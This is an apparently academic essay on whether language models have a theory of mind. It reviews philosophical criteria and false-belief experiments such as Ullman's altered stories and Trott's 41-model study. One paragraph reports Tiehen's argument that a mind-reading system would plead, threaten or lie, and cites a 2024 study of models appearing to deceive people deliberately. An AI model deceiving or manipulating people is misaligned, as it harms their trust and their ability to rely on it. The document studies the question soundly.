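| One of a hundred separate rules | What Maxi does if he believes it is in cupboard 3 and wants to eat it | 1 |
| The shared state for the belief about cupboard 3 | What he does with that belief, whatever he wants | 10 |
| The shared state for the desire to eat it | What he does with that desire, wherever he believes it is | 10 |
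| Both of these shared states | Everything that involves the belief, the desire or both | 19 |
| The mechanism that combines them | All of them | 100 |

(The total for both shared states is 19 rather than 20 because one prediction involves both.)

Ten answers that change together are evidence of a shared state, but that state need not represent a belief. If all ten stories contain the words "cupboard 3", the researchers may have changed the predictor's record of those words. To rule this out, they would need stories in which Maxi forms the same belief in different ways, either by seeing the chocolate there or by hearing about it from his sister. Changing the state that represents his belief should change the predictions in every story, but not the answer about where the chocolate really is.

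### Making the changes in a network

Evidence about human tacit knowledge comes mostly from learning, forgetting and injury, because nobody can remove one word's meaning from a person's brain and see what else the person loses. Researchers can deliberately make changes like this in a language model. Such interventions test the Evans-Davies criterion more directly than probes do, because the criterion requires a state to *cause* the answers.

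Different parts of the theory require different interventions, however. Researchers can test for a record of Maxi's belief, which belongs to one story, by copying activations from another run. The Action principle applies to every story, so whatever plays its role must lie in the weights and the computation they carry out. To test for it, researchers would have to disable part of that computation and see whether, in stories of every kind, the model fails at predictions that depend on combining beliefs with desires.

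A 1990 argument by the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon casts doubt on whether networks contain separate parts of this sort. They were considering connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind by networks of simple units, from which language models descend. They argued that folk psychology treats beliefs as separate states. A person can gain or lose one belief at a time, and one belief can cause an action while another that would also have justified it plays no part. They trained a small network to judge sixteen propositions, such as "dogs have fur", and a second network to judge the same sixteen and one more. The two networks' weights differed throughout, and no identifiable part of the second stored the extra proposition. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people do not have beliefs as folk psychology conceives of them.

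They asked whether a network could *have* beliefs, not whether it could use a theory about the beliefs of others, but their worry applies to such a theory too. If all of a network's principles are mixed together in the same weights, researchers may have no way to change the answers that depend on one principle without changing the rest. Heal raised a similar possibility about people, if the brain turns out to be "a great connectionist tangle inside our skulls".

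A state can be spread over many units and still be separable. A model's record of Maxi's belief might be a pattern across thousands of activations, which researchers could change while preserving the pattern for the chocolate's real location. Ramsey and his colleagues doubted that activation patterns could be beliefs, because the patterns are fleeting and beliefs last. Their objection is weak against a record of Maxi's belief, which needs to last only as long as the story, but stronger against the theory's principles, which have to last from one story to the next.

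### The spare heart

Heal thinks the Evans-Davies criterion counts too many things as theories. She imagines someone who uses a spare heart to predict how other people's hearts will behave. To find out what climbing three flights of stairs will do to a friend's heart rate, they give the spare heart the corresponding inputs and observe the result. The spare heart's size, layout and muscle resilience each affect a whole group of predictions, just as separate principles in a theory of hearts would, and if one of these features changes, the predictions in its group change together. By the criterion, the owner has a tacit theory of hearts simply because they have a heart they can use to make predictions.

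The same reasoning makes it harder to distinguish theory from simulation. Someone who predicts what Maxi will do by running their own decision-making on his beliefs and desires would also show the right pattern of shared causes, and so would count as using a theory. Robins notes that both theory-theorists, including Davies, and simulation theorists, such as Goldman, have resisted this conclusion.

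Davies's remedy depends on what the internal states represent. A predictor who applies a psychological theory goes from a state that represents *Maxi believes the chocolate is in X* to one that represents *Maxi will open X*. A simulator who imagines being Maxi works with *the chocolate is in X*, which is about chocolate, not anyone's mind. Heal objects that the simulator must still begin with a thought about what Maxi believes and end with one about what he will do, or lose track of the difference between Maxi and themselves.

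Even if Davies's remedy does not settle the human dispute, it suggests what to look for in a language model. A network might answer the question about Maxi by ignoring his mother's move and continuing the story as if the chocolate were still in X, without any state that represents a belief as *Maxi's*. Such a network should make mistakes when the story also includes a sister who wrongly believes that the chocolate is in cupboard Z, and the questions switch between her, Maxi and the real location. To answer them all, the network has to represent the real location and the two beliefs separately, and record whose belief is whose.

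### Coherence, abstractness and consistency

Shared states should also have detectable effects on a system's answers. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) name three properties that predictions should have if they come from a theory of mind, and measure them in GPT-4o.

Coherence means that predictions combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically within one kind of situation. Suppose Maxi wants to visit his grandmother and believes that the last bus has gone. A coherent predictor might predict that he will walk if she lives ten minutes away and stay at home if the walk would take three hours. If the walk would take three hours but he wrongly believes that another bus is due, it should predict that he will go to the bus stop. A predictor is not coherent if it uses his belief when the journey is short but predicts that he will go to the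 stop for every long journey, even when he believes that there are no more buses.

Abstractness requires the same principles to apply when the surface details of a situation change but its logical structure does not. Suppose a nurse leaves her notes in room 4 for a meeting and goes to see a patient. While she is away, a colleague moves the meeting and her notes to room 9, and nobody tells her. A predictor that says Maxi will look in the old cupboard should also say the nurse will go back to room 4, not to room 9. Hu and colleagues recommend tests with this design. They describe one in which a system learns from examples of someone saving effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking round a pit. The system then has to predict what someone will do when they can go through a hole in a barrier instead of round it.

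A system is consistent if the actions it predicts from mental states agree with the mental states it infers from actions. Suppose it is told that Maxi wants to make the three-hour journey and has gone to the bus stop. It might infer that he believes a bus is due. If it inferred instead that he believes the last bus has gone, but would predict from that belief that he will stay at home, it would be inconsistent. Many beliefs can lead to the same action, so Muchovej and colleagues include a lenient measure that accepts any inferred mental state from which the system would predict the action it was asked to explain.

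A false theory can be consistent. A child who thinks people always look for things where they really are will predict that Maxi goes to Y for his chocolate. When Maxi opens X instead, the child may infer that he wants something in X. That inference is wrong, but it fits the same theory as the child's prediction.

None of these properties proves that a system meets the Evans-Davies criterion, since a large enough lookup table could have all three. Inconsistent answers don't prove that a system fails the criterion, either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theory-theory standardly assumes that prediction and explanation are symmetrical, but a system might predict actions through shared states and explain them in a quite separate way. Its explanations could then contradict its predictions, even though it meets the criterion for the principles it uses in prediction.

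### Many narrow theories

Muchovej and colleagues suggest that a language model might have many narrow causal models, each working in its own domain, instead of one theory or a set of separate rules. It could have one causal model for objects that someone moves, another for misleading labels and a third for rumours. Such a language model would be coherent, and could be consistent, within each kind of story, but it would not be abstract.

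The cupboard example can be extended with a hundred predictions about office workers who have heard rumours, again based on ten beliefs and ten desires. If one mechanism in the model combines beliefs with desires in both kinds of story, damaging it spoils all two hundred predictions. If each kind of story has its own mechanism, damaging either one spoils a hundred. If every case has its own rule, damaging a rule spoils one prediction. The difference between a theory and a rule is therefore a matter of degree, and a theory so narrow that it covers only one story is a rule.

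Even a narrow theory would be an achievement. A system whose theory covered only stories about moved objects could still predict what a character in such a story would do given a new combination of belief and desire. A system that relied on a list of separate rules couldn't make that prediction because it would have no rule for that combination.

However, a model that fails with the nurse may still have only one theory. It may fail to infer that she doesn't know about the move, perhaps because its training text seldom mentions meetings that change rooms while someone is away. Researchers could test this by changing the model's activations to represent her false belief. If the model then predicts that she will go to room 4, it can use her belief to predict her action, and the fault lies in working out what she believes.

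### Whether human adults would pass

Muchovej and colleagues expect a system with a theory of mind to score at or near the maximum on abstractness and consistency, though people might not score that high. They don't use human performance as the benchmark because a model might have a different theory of mind from people.

Three-year-olds who explain a mistaken search by what someone thought, but fail to predict such a search, are inconsistent by this standard. Davies describes an experiment by Josef Perner and Deborrah Howes with children old enough to say correctly where a character called John thinks the chocolates are. Many of them said that John would answer no if someone asked him whether he *knows* where the chocolates are. Davies points out that the wording of the question may have confused them.

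Adults do better, but not perfectly. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which small changes to false-belief stories lowered the scores of both people and language models, although the models fell further behind people. Adult reasoning outside mindreading can also depend heavily on subject matter. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students which cards to turn over to check a rule. Most failed when the rule was about letters and numbers, but most succeeded when a rule with the same logical form was about the legal drinking age. People also sometimes use lookup tables, as Hu and colleagues observe of multiplication. Someone who knows 7 × 8 by heart does not calculate it, and a psychologist who has told the Maxi story for thirty years may remember what Maxi believes without working it out.

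If adults scored well below the maximum on the same questions, a similar score from a language model could not show that it lacks a theory, unless people lack one too. Muchovej and colleagues have a good reason not to require a model's theory to have human *content*, but this does not establish how reliably a system must apply a theory to count as having one. Knowing how well people do helps answer that question, which is why Hu and colleagues recommend measuring human performance instead of assuming it would be perfect.

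A defender of theory-theory could say that adults have a single theory but apply it imperfectly because they forget details, misread questions or lose concentration. The same defence must then apply to language models, which may fail because a story is long or a word is unfamiliar. But if people's errors varied with the subject matter of the stories even when the stories were equally demanding in these ways, that would be evidence that adults, too, rely on many narrow theories.

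## Learning about beliefs from text alone

A child learns about beliefs while living among people who have them, whereas a language model spends the first and longest part of its training only predicting the next piece of text. Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that this training could give a model a theory of how mental states cause behaviour, however well it answers questions about Maxi. If such a theory could not arise from text at all, there would be no parts of it for researchers to find inside a model.

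### Tiehen's causal argument

In 2026 the philosopher Justin Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argued that it could not:

1. A theory of mind is a causal theory. Its principles concern what beliefs, desires and other mental states cause.
2. Language models cannot learn or understand causal relations.
3. So language models do not have a theory of mind.

(He adds that they therefore cannot assert anything, because a speaker who asserts something intends to affect what a listener believes.)

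Tiehen assumes the first premise, theory-theory, and sets simulation theory aside, so a reader who rejects theory-theory can still ask what would follow if it were true. He uses Lewis's method of defining mental words to explain why causation matters so much. A toy theory might have three principles: bodily damage causes pain, pain causes anxiety, and anxiety causes nail-biting. Replacing the mental words with variables gives "bodily damage causes x, x causes y, and y causes nail-biting". Someone who had never heard of pain or anxiety could learn from this sentence what the two words mean. But they would already have to understand "causes", because the sentence uses that word without defining it.

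The second premise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who arranges claims about the world on three levels. Claims on the lowest level are about associations, such as P(y | x), the probability of y in cases where x happens. Claims on the middle level are about interventions, such as P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if someone makes x happen. Claims on the top level are about what would have happened if x had been different.

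Associations do not determine the effects of interventions. Tiehen gives an example from the Spanish city of Murcia, where church records from 1600 to 1836 show that the chance of rain on a given day was 71% higher if prayers for rain had taken place within the past month. The economists who studied the records think that drought makes people pray and also tends to bring on rain. The records would also fit if prayer caused rain, but only then would an extra prayer help. Pearl argues that to choose between these explanations, a learner needs some causal assumptions that did not come from the associations. Standard neural networks start without any, so in his view they cannot learn causes from their data, however much of it they have. Tiehen acknowledges that other researchers dispute this.

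The same problem arises with Maxi. Imagine a collection of stories in which people's beliefs about where things are always come from what they last saw. In 80% of these stories, a person who believes the chocolate is in X goes to X. Two causal accounts fit:

- seeing → belief → search
- belief ← seeing → search

On the second account, seeing the chocolate causes both a belief and a search, and the belief has no effect on the search. The two accounts give different predictions if someone changes Maxi's belief without changing what he has seen. Suppose he last saw the chocolate in Y, and his sister convinces him with a lie that it is now in X. P(Maxi opens X | do(he believes it is in X)) is 0.8 on the first account but 0.2 on the second, where he usually goes to the place he last saw the chocolate. A model trained only on the original stories would have no evidence about which account is right.

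### Text that reports interventions

Real stories, however, are full of lies, forged letters and disguises. Each of these intervenes on what somebody believes, and the text usually goes on to report what the deceived person did. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a passive learner's data can include the results of interventions. For example, someone who reads about an experiment can learn from its results without having run it.

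They tested the idea with a program that had to work out how five quantities, A to E, affected one another. The causal links changed from one episode to the next. In each episode, the program could first set each quantity in turn and observe the effect on the others. It then had to make one particular quantity as large as possible. During training, it only learned to predict the actions of an expert program, much as a language model learns to predict text. In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly.

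The researchers then let the program act for itself in episodes where E depended mostly on D. It found the new link and used it to earn nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices also matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever action had changed the target most or relying on correlations between the quantities.

A second set of experiments bears more directly on text, because it involved explanations. Objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and in training the object that earned a reward was always unique in all three respects. The rewards therefore didn't show which feature mattered, just as the records from Murcia didn't show whether prayer mattered. But some programs also learned to predict explanations that mentioned shape, and others learned to predict explanations that mentioned texture. When each feature was later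 unique to a different object, the programs tended to choose by the feature mentioned in their explanations. Stories and conversations contain many such explanations about people, such as "he went back to the old cupboard because he thought it was still there".

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that had learned only by predicting text. They gave it four worked examples of experimenting with objects, in which the feature that mattered was always one of the same two, and then tested it on a case in which the third feature mattered. Chinchilla could handle the new case only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

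Pearl's point about pure associations still stands, but these results undermine the assumption that text offers a learner nothing more. Tiehen could reply that a language model only learns which strings of words follow which, even when those strings describe interventions. But the program trained on the expert's actions also only learned to predict a sequence, and it could still find and use a causal link that never appeared in its training data.

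The program in these experiments, however, learned how to discover causes by trying things out, and a model that reads about Maxi cannot try anything out on him. It would need to have learned beforehand how beliefs affect actions. The experiments also involved only small, simple systems and did not concern minds. They give us good reason not to accept Tiehen's second premise on principle, but they do not show that language models have learned how beliefs affect actions.

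His first premise may also require more than a tacit theory needs. By the Evans-Davies criterion, a system uses the Action principle if some state in it leads from what a person believes and wants to a prediction of what the person will do. Researchers can test whether the system still predicts correctly when a belief arises in an unusual way, as when Maxi's sister lies to him. The system must pass that test, but it doesn't need a concept of causation that it could also apply to rain or prayer.

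### Mental states and mental words

Tiehen still has to explain why language models do fairly well on false-belief tasks. He points out that people need a theory to infer mental states because those states are hidden, whereas the words for them are visible in text. In the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as easy to see as "crying". A model could learn how words such as "believe" and "want" are associated with other words, and use those associations to answer questions about beliefs without inferring any hidden causes.

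Learning about beliefs from text works best when the text spells out what people think. In the usual false-belief story, Maxi goes out, his mother moves the chocolate, and the reader has to work out where he now believes it is. A model can't work this out from associations with the word "believe". It has to use the information about who was present, although it might do so by applying a rule about seeing, without representing beliefs.

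Tiehen has a second reason for doubt. He argues that a theory of mind is so useful that a system with one would use it all the time, by pleading, threatening or lying to get what it wanted. He finds the evidence of such behaviour "very underwhelming". The unconvincing cases he discusses date from 2023, and he grants that a 2024 study in which models appeared to deceive people deliberately is relevant. The argument also depends on the model having goals that manipulation would serve, and a model without such goals might understand people well but have no reason to manipulate them.

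### Gopnik: a way of passing on what people know

Gopnik, whose work on children did much to establish theory-theory, thinks it is a mistake to treat language models as minds. *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) describes the models as cultural technologies, which help people pass on what they know. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) calls the debate about large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived" and argues that the models let people use information that others have accumulated. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, a co-author of the 2025 paper, compares the models with writing and printing. Culture always travels between minds in some outward form, such as speech or diagrams, and Shalizi (2025) sees language models as a new form of information retrieval that changes how it travels.

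A child who expects Maxi to go to Y and sees him go to X learns something about people. Training also corrects a language model that gives a high probability to "Y" where the text has "X", but it moves the model toward what somebody wrote, whether or not people behave that way. If novelists tended to exaggerate how often people act for clear reasons, training would reward the model for reproducing the exaggeration.

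This difference between the two learners is important, but it does not settle whether a language model has a theory of mind. A theory can be false, and someone can hold one without having discovered it. Most people who believe that the earth goes round the sun, for example, have never checked this themselves. If Heyes is right that people acquire mindreading from their culture, a technology that passes on culture might pass on mindreading too.

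When asked about a character someone invented this morning, a language model gives an answer that a library of every existing novel would not contain. Something in its computation must therefore apply what it learned from old texts to the new one. This kind of retrieval could rely on a close match with a familiar story or on a general principle about belief. Calling the model a cultural technology describes what people can do with it and is compatible with either.

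Gopnik's view is more convincing as an account of what a model could not do. During this kind of training, a network can check a principle of folk psychology only against behaviour that someone has written down. If everyone who wrote about people shared a mistaken principle, the model would probably learn it too, whereas a child might notice that people do not behave that way.

### Forty-one models and a bottle of wine

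One way to find out what prediction teaches is to test many language models on the same stories and compare them with people. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) did this with 41 models from five families, whose weights anyone can download. The stories came from a 2023 study by Trott and others, who wrote them from scratch so that no model would have seen them in training. That study tested only one model, a version of GPT-3 that is no longer available.

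In one story, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is out, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes home and wants to put out the wine, and the passage ends mid-sentence: "David thinks the wine is in the". There are twelve scenarios like this, each in sixteen versions (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), for a total of 192 passages. David either misses the move or watches it before he goes out. The last sentence either uses a word such as "thinks" or just describes what he does, as in "David goes to get the wine from the". The researchers also varied which place the passage mentions first and which it mentions last, and each passage mentions both places twice, so neither the order nor the number of mentions reveals the answer.

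For each passage, Trott and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two places as the next word:

log odds = log p(garage) − log p(fridge)

A positive number means the model favours the garage, the old location, which is correct if David missed the move and wrong if he watched it. A model is *sensitive* to what David knows if its log odds are reliably higher when he missed the move. A sensitive model can still often be wrong. For example, if its log odds were −3 when he watched and −1 when he missed the move, they would differ in the right direction, but the model would favour the fridge both times.

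Fourteen of the 41 models, or 34%, were sensitive, all in the right direction. Average accuracy over all the models was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the best model reached 74.5%. The comparison group of 613 people, who each completed a single passage, were right about 82.7% of the time. (That people fall well short of 100% on such short stories is a reason not to expect perfect scores from a system that has a theory.)

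Larger models generally did better. A tenfold increase in the number of weights went with a gain of about eight percentage points in accuracy. After accounting for size, neither the amount of training text nor later training to follow instructions made a reliable difference. But the most accurate model was OLMo 2 13B, an openly documented model with 13 billion weights, which beat the larger model in its own family. In a supplementary test, Trott and colleagues ran seven bigger models, most with about 70 billion weights. All seven were sensitive to what the character knew, but none beat OLMo 2 13B, and their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%.

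The verb is the same whether David watches the move or misses it, so associations with "thinks" cannot explain why a model's answers differ between the two versions. The model must be using whether he watched. This counts against Tiehen's explanation in its simplest form. But a model could still get these stories right with the rule that people look for a thing where they last saw it, since none of the twelve scenarios separates what a character has seen from what the character believes.

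The verb did have an effect of its own. Both people and models were more likely to choose the old place when the sentence said that David "thinks" the wine is somewhere than when it described him going to get it, even if he had watched the move. This makes some sense, because someone who was sure that the wine was in the fridge would not normally say "David thinks it's in the fridge", so "thinks" can hint that the belief is wrong. The effect in people fell at the 49th percentile of the effects in the models. A learner could pick up this hint from how people use the word, without modelling David's situation.

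What David knew, by contrast, affected people's answers more than it affected any model's. Trott and colleagues also tested whether the models' probabilities could account for people's answers. For all 41 models, they could predict people's answers better from the model's log odds and whether David had watched the move than from the log odds alone. The added information would not have helped if people relied only on the regularities that these models had learned from text. The best model's log odds accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers across passages.

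The other 74% could still come from language, because a better learner might extract more from text than these models do. Trott and colleagues did not test the strongest commercial models, which they think could plausibly do better, but the developers of those models disclose too little about the training for anyone to credit the result to text alone. The models they did test had to answer with their next word, without working through the story first. People, however, score higher after hearing and reading far less language than these models train on, so they must either learn more from each sentence or draw on something besides language.

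### What happens during training

Judging from the earlier discussion of children, signs that a learner is building a theory include errors that follow from a simpler theory and improvement across different tasks at about the same time. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tracked how answers to the same 192 passages changed over training, using copies of the models that the developers had saved along the way. They studied three models from the OLMo 2 family and several from an older family, Pythia, which had trained on less than a tenth as much text.

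Pythia models of every size stayed at chance, as did the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has one billion weights. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights improved, late in the main stage of training. Improvement seems to require both a large network and a great deal of text. By the time it improved, the 13-billion-weight model had processed trillions of words and pieces of words, orders of magnitude more than anyone hears or reads in a lifetime.

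Before the improvement, the model mostly named the place where the wine really was, as a three-year-old does. When David had missed the move and the sentence did not contain "thinks", the model was right in only about 30% of cases, averaged over the main stage of training. When he had watched the move, it was right in 78%. Random guessing would have been right about half the time in both cases.

Towards the end of the main stage, accuracy on these difficult false-belief passages suddenly rose and ended slightly above chance. At the same time, accuracy suddenly fell on an easier kind of passage, in which David watches the move and the sentence says what he "thinks". The fall suggests that the model had not acquired a new theory, because a learner that had just grasped that people act on their beliefs should not start getting true beliefs wrong.

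A simpler change could produce both results. Suppose the model comes to favour the old place a little more in every passage, whatever David knows. The following numbers are invented:

| David | Last sentence | Log odds before | Log odds after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| missed the move | "thinks" | +1.0 | +2.5 | stays right |
| missed the move | "goes to get" | −1.0 | +0.5 | wrong, then right |
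| watched the move | "thinks" | −1.0 | +0.5 | right, then wrong |
| watched the move | "goes to get" | −3.0 | −1.5 | stays right |

All four numbers rise by 1.5. The gap between when David misses the move and when he watches it stays at 2, so the model has become no more sensitive to what David knows, yet its answers improve in one row and get worse in another. The real model's sensitivity may well have changed too, but a jump in accuracy on false-belief passages is poor evidence for a new theory when accuracy on true-belief passages drops at the same time.

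Children show a similar dip on true beliefs. Fabricius attributes it to children following a rule that people go wrong when something has interrupted their view of a scene. The true-belief stories here also involve an interruption, because David watches the move, leaves and comes back. But such a rule would cause errors with either wording, whereas Rivière and colleagues report the drop in the passages with "thinks". The hint in that verb seems a better explanation for the model's errors.

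Rivière and colleagues also tested whether the model tracked the basic facts of the story, such as where the object started and ended up, who put it in its original place and who moved it. Tracking these facts should be a precondition for working out who believes what, and the 13-billion-parameter model did generally learn to answer questions about them earlier and better than questions about false beliefs. But when asked who had put the object in its original place, it tended to name the person who later moved it. For example, it often answered correctly when asked what David thought about the wine, but failed to identify him as the person who had stored it.

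The model also made mistakes about Marta. She moved the wine herself, so she knows where it is, but after the words "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model gave the higher probability to the garage. It favoured the garage more strongly in stories where David had missed the move. A theory of mind has to connect each belief with the person who holds it, but here David's ignorance affected the model's answers about Marta. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have "a collection of overlapping sensitivities" instead of a single ability.

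The learning curves therefore fit neither a clean change of theory nor a steady gain. The early errors and the order of learning are what one would expect from a learner building a theory, but the late jump is too lopsided for a clean change. All the stories are about moved objects, so the study could not show whether answers about misleading labels, for example, improve at the same time, which would be better evidence of a shared new idea. Further training on example answers and on ratings of answers also helped the 13-billion-parameter model with the difficult false-belief passages, so its final score does not come from text prediction alone.

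### What stories could teach instead of a theory

Hutto's narrative practice hypothesis holds that people become competent in folk psychology through stories, and so offers another account of what a learner could get from text. In Hutto's account, adults usually tell the stories and talk about them with the children. A story shows how a person's beliefs, desires and circumstances together explain what they did. After hearing enough stories, children know what a satisfying explanation of an action looks like and when it is appropriate to ask for one. On this view, they have learned a practice, and nothing in their heads needs to correspond to principles such as Perception or Action.

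A language model is trained on an enormous number of these stories, but it lacks some of what Hutto's account requires. In his view, children come to stories with some practical grasp of what it is to want or believe something, and stories teach them how these attitudes work together. A newly initialised network has no such grasp. It also has no adult to talk with about why Maxi went to the wrong cupboard, and the earlier training study with deceptive objects suggests that such conversation matters.

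New cases strengthen Overgaard and Michael's objection that a child who learned from stories as Hutto describes would thereby acquire a theory of mind. The story of Maxi and the story of the nurse whose meeting changes rooms share almost no nouns. If hearing the first helps someone understand the second, they must have learned something more general than facts about chocolate and cupboards. The obvious candidate is a theory, in the weak sense Leslie described, of how people's beliefs, formed by what they have seen and heard, lead them to act.

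Hutto could answer that a skill can be general without resting on general principles. An experienced cook can rescue a sauce they have never made because it resembles others they have rescued. In the same way, someone might understand the nurse because her situation resembles Maxi's and many others they remember. This alternative is coherent, but Hutto would have to explain what makes two situations resemble each other. If they resemble each other because someone in each has missed a change and now has a false belief, then the person who notices the resemblance is already sorting situations by what people believe, and it is hard to say how this differs from applying a theory.

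The two accounts lead to different expectations for a language model. A model that relies on resemblance to familiar stories should do worse as a story's wording and setting become less familiar, even if the logic stays the same. It should also give wrong answers when a story looks like a standard false-belief task but contains a detail that changes the answer, such as a glass door through which Maxi can see his mother. A model that represents what Maxi has seen and believes should still answer correctly, because the glass door changes what he sees and therefore what he believes.

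## Familiar false-belief stories with small changes

In February 2023, Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that recent language models could pass false-belief tasks, and suggested that the ability had emerged as a by-product of learning to predict text. According to Discover Magazine's *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?*, GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, got nine out of ten answers right. Later that month, the psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes to two of Kosinski's stories so that the original answers were no longer right, but GPT-3.5 mostly kept giving those answers.

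Those models are now several generations old, but any model might do well on a familiar story and badly on a near copy of it. Researchers still disagree about what they could infer from that about how the model produces its answers.

### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

One of Kosinski's stories is a version of the crayon-box task. Sam finds a bag she has never seen. It holds popcorn but is labeled "chocolate", and she cannot see inside. She reads the label. As with David's wine, researchers then compare the probabilities of two possible next words. After "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. When Sam opened the bag and looked inside, it gave "popcorn" 100%, so it was not just repeating the label. In a third prompt, Sam was delighted to find the bag, and the text continued "She loves eating". GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" 82%, which is also right because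 she is pleased about what she thinks she has found.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, describes the dilemma Kosinski drew from such results. Either the tests are valid and models that pass them have a theory of mind, or the models have no theory of mind and psychologists need to rethink the tests they have used on children for decades. Kosinski favoured the first option. Ullman thought GPT-3.5 had not really passed, and altered the stories to show it.

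Four of his changes are to the story about Sam's bag. The other four are to a story in which John puts a cat in a basket before he goes to school. While John is away, Mark moves the cat to a box.

| Change to the story | What the character should believe | GPT-3.5's probability for the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | nothing in particular | 98% |
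| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes the friend | popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | 87% |
| The cat's two containers are transparent | box | 94% |
| The cat is *on* the basket, then *on* the box, and John looks round the room | box | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | box | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | box | 99% |

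Shapira and colleagues then applied alterations of this kind to Kosinski's stories more systematically. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty, Bergen and colleagues, 2024) reports that with a transparent container, GPT-3.5 and its successor GPT-4 were both right only 18.8% of the time. Guessing between the two foods would have been right about half the time. Young children also do worse than chance on false-belief tasks, but they answer as if everyone knew the facts, whereas the models attributed a false belief to someone who could see the truth.

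Kosinski revised his tasks after reviewers criticised them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), which describes the new version, each false-belief story has three companions in which the character's belief is true because the character looks into the container, the label is correct, or someone tells the character what is inside. All four stories also appear with the two objects or places swapped, and each of the eight versions has one question about the facts and one about the character's belief. A model solves a task only if it gets all sixteen answers right. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%, which Kosinski compares to the performance of six-year-old children.

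The fall from nine in ten to 20% is less severe than it looks, because solving a task requires answering all 16 questions correctly. A model that gets each question right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would solve only about 19% of tasks (0.9¹⁶). By the same calculation, GPT-4's 75% corresponds to about 98% accuracy on each question. These figures are only a rough guide, because real errors tend to cluster in the harder stories and Kosinski also reports that the revisions themselves lowered the scores.

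GPT-4 did particularly well on the story of Sam's bag. It gave "popcorn" 88.5% when Sam looked inside the bag before reading the label, and 99.6% when a cousin phoned to tell her about the popcorn. The cousin's call resembles the trusted friend in Ullman's story, which GPT-3.5 got wrong, but the cousin calls after Sam reads the label, while Ullman's friend tells her before. Ullman had found that GPT-3.5 strongly favored the label when Sam read it at the end. A model that relied on whatever Sam last read or heard would therefore get Kosinski's story right and Ullman's wrong. However, it would also fail when Sam looks inside before reading the label, a version GPT-4 mostly got right.

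### The argument from fragility

Ullman's argument is roughly that someone who uses a theory to predict Sam's belief will have no trouble with the altered stories, because the theory covers them too. GPT-3.5 got them wrong, so he concludes that its right answers to the original stories must have come from something narrower, such as a rule that people believe labels.

He does not think that many successes can outweigh such failures. A machine that answers a hundred sums like 5 × 5 but fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably memorised the easy ones, and nobody should report that it multiplies with over 99% accuracy. This is a fair point about averages, but a person who knows how to multiply may also get 213 × 261 wrong. The kind of mistake would help distinguish the two. Someone who forgets to carry a digit might write 55,493 instead of 55,593, while a machine that has memorised its sums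 might give the answer to a different one.

The mistakes on the altered stories do look like answers to a different question, namely the original one. That seems to favour Ullman's explanation. To see whether it does, consider everything that a user of the four principles from Maxi's story would need to work out about the transparent bag:

1. The label is on the bag, so Sam looks at the bag when she reads it.
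2. The bag is transparent, so the popcorn is in view.
3. Sam notices the popcorn and recognises what it is.
4. By Perception, she comes to believe that the bag contains popcorn.
5. The label says "chocolate". She might ordinarily trust a label, as she would trust a person, but she can see that this one is wrong.
6. She is delighted to have found a bag that she believes contains popcorn, so she probably loves popcorn.

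The first two steps concern labels and plastic rather than the mind, so someone who understands beliefs perfectly could still miss them. That person would treat the bag as opaque and conclude, by the same reasoning as in the original story, that Sam believes it contains chocolate. A model that had memorised the original story would give the same wrong answer, so researchers cannot tell from that answer whether a model memorised the story or understands beliefs but missed those steps.

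### Spelling out the missing steps

Pi and colleagues tried to find the step at which models go wrong by stating one step at a time in the story. They used fourteen stories about transparent containers, collected twenty answers per story from each model, and asked what the character, delighted with her find, loves eating. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would give 50%. They tested the two alternative additions (the label's words and "visualises") only on GPT-4, because OpenAI had by then withdrawn the version of GPT-3.5 they had been using.

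| What the story says | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| It is "see-through" instead | 19% | 20% |
| It is transparent, and anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads, looks and recognises what the label says | – | 27% |
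| She reads, looks and visualises what is inside | – | 56% |
| She reads, looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

A review by Keller and Eisenmann (July 2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, cites this experiment as evidence that many of the models' errors come from limited knowledge of the world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. They point out that a language model has never seen a transparent bag, and that spelling out the implications removes many of the mistakes.

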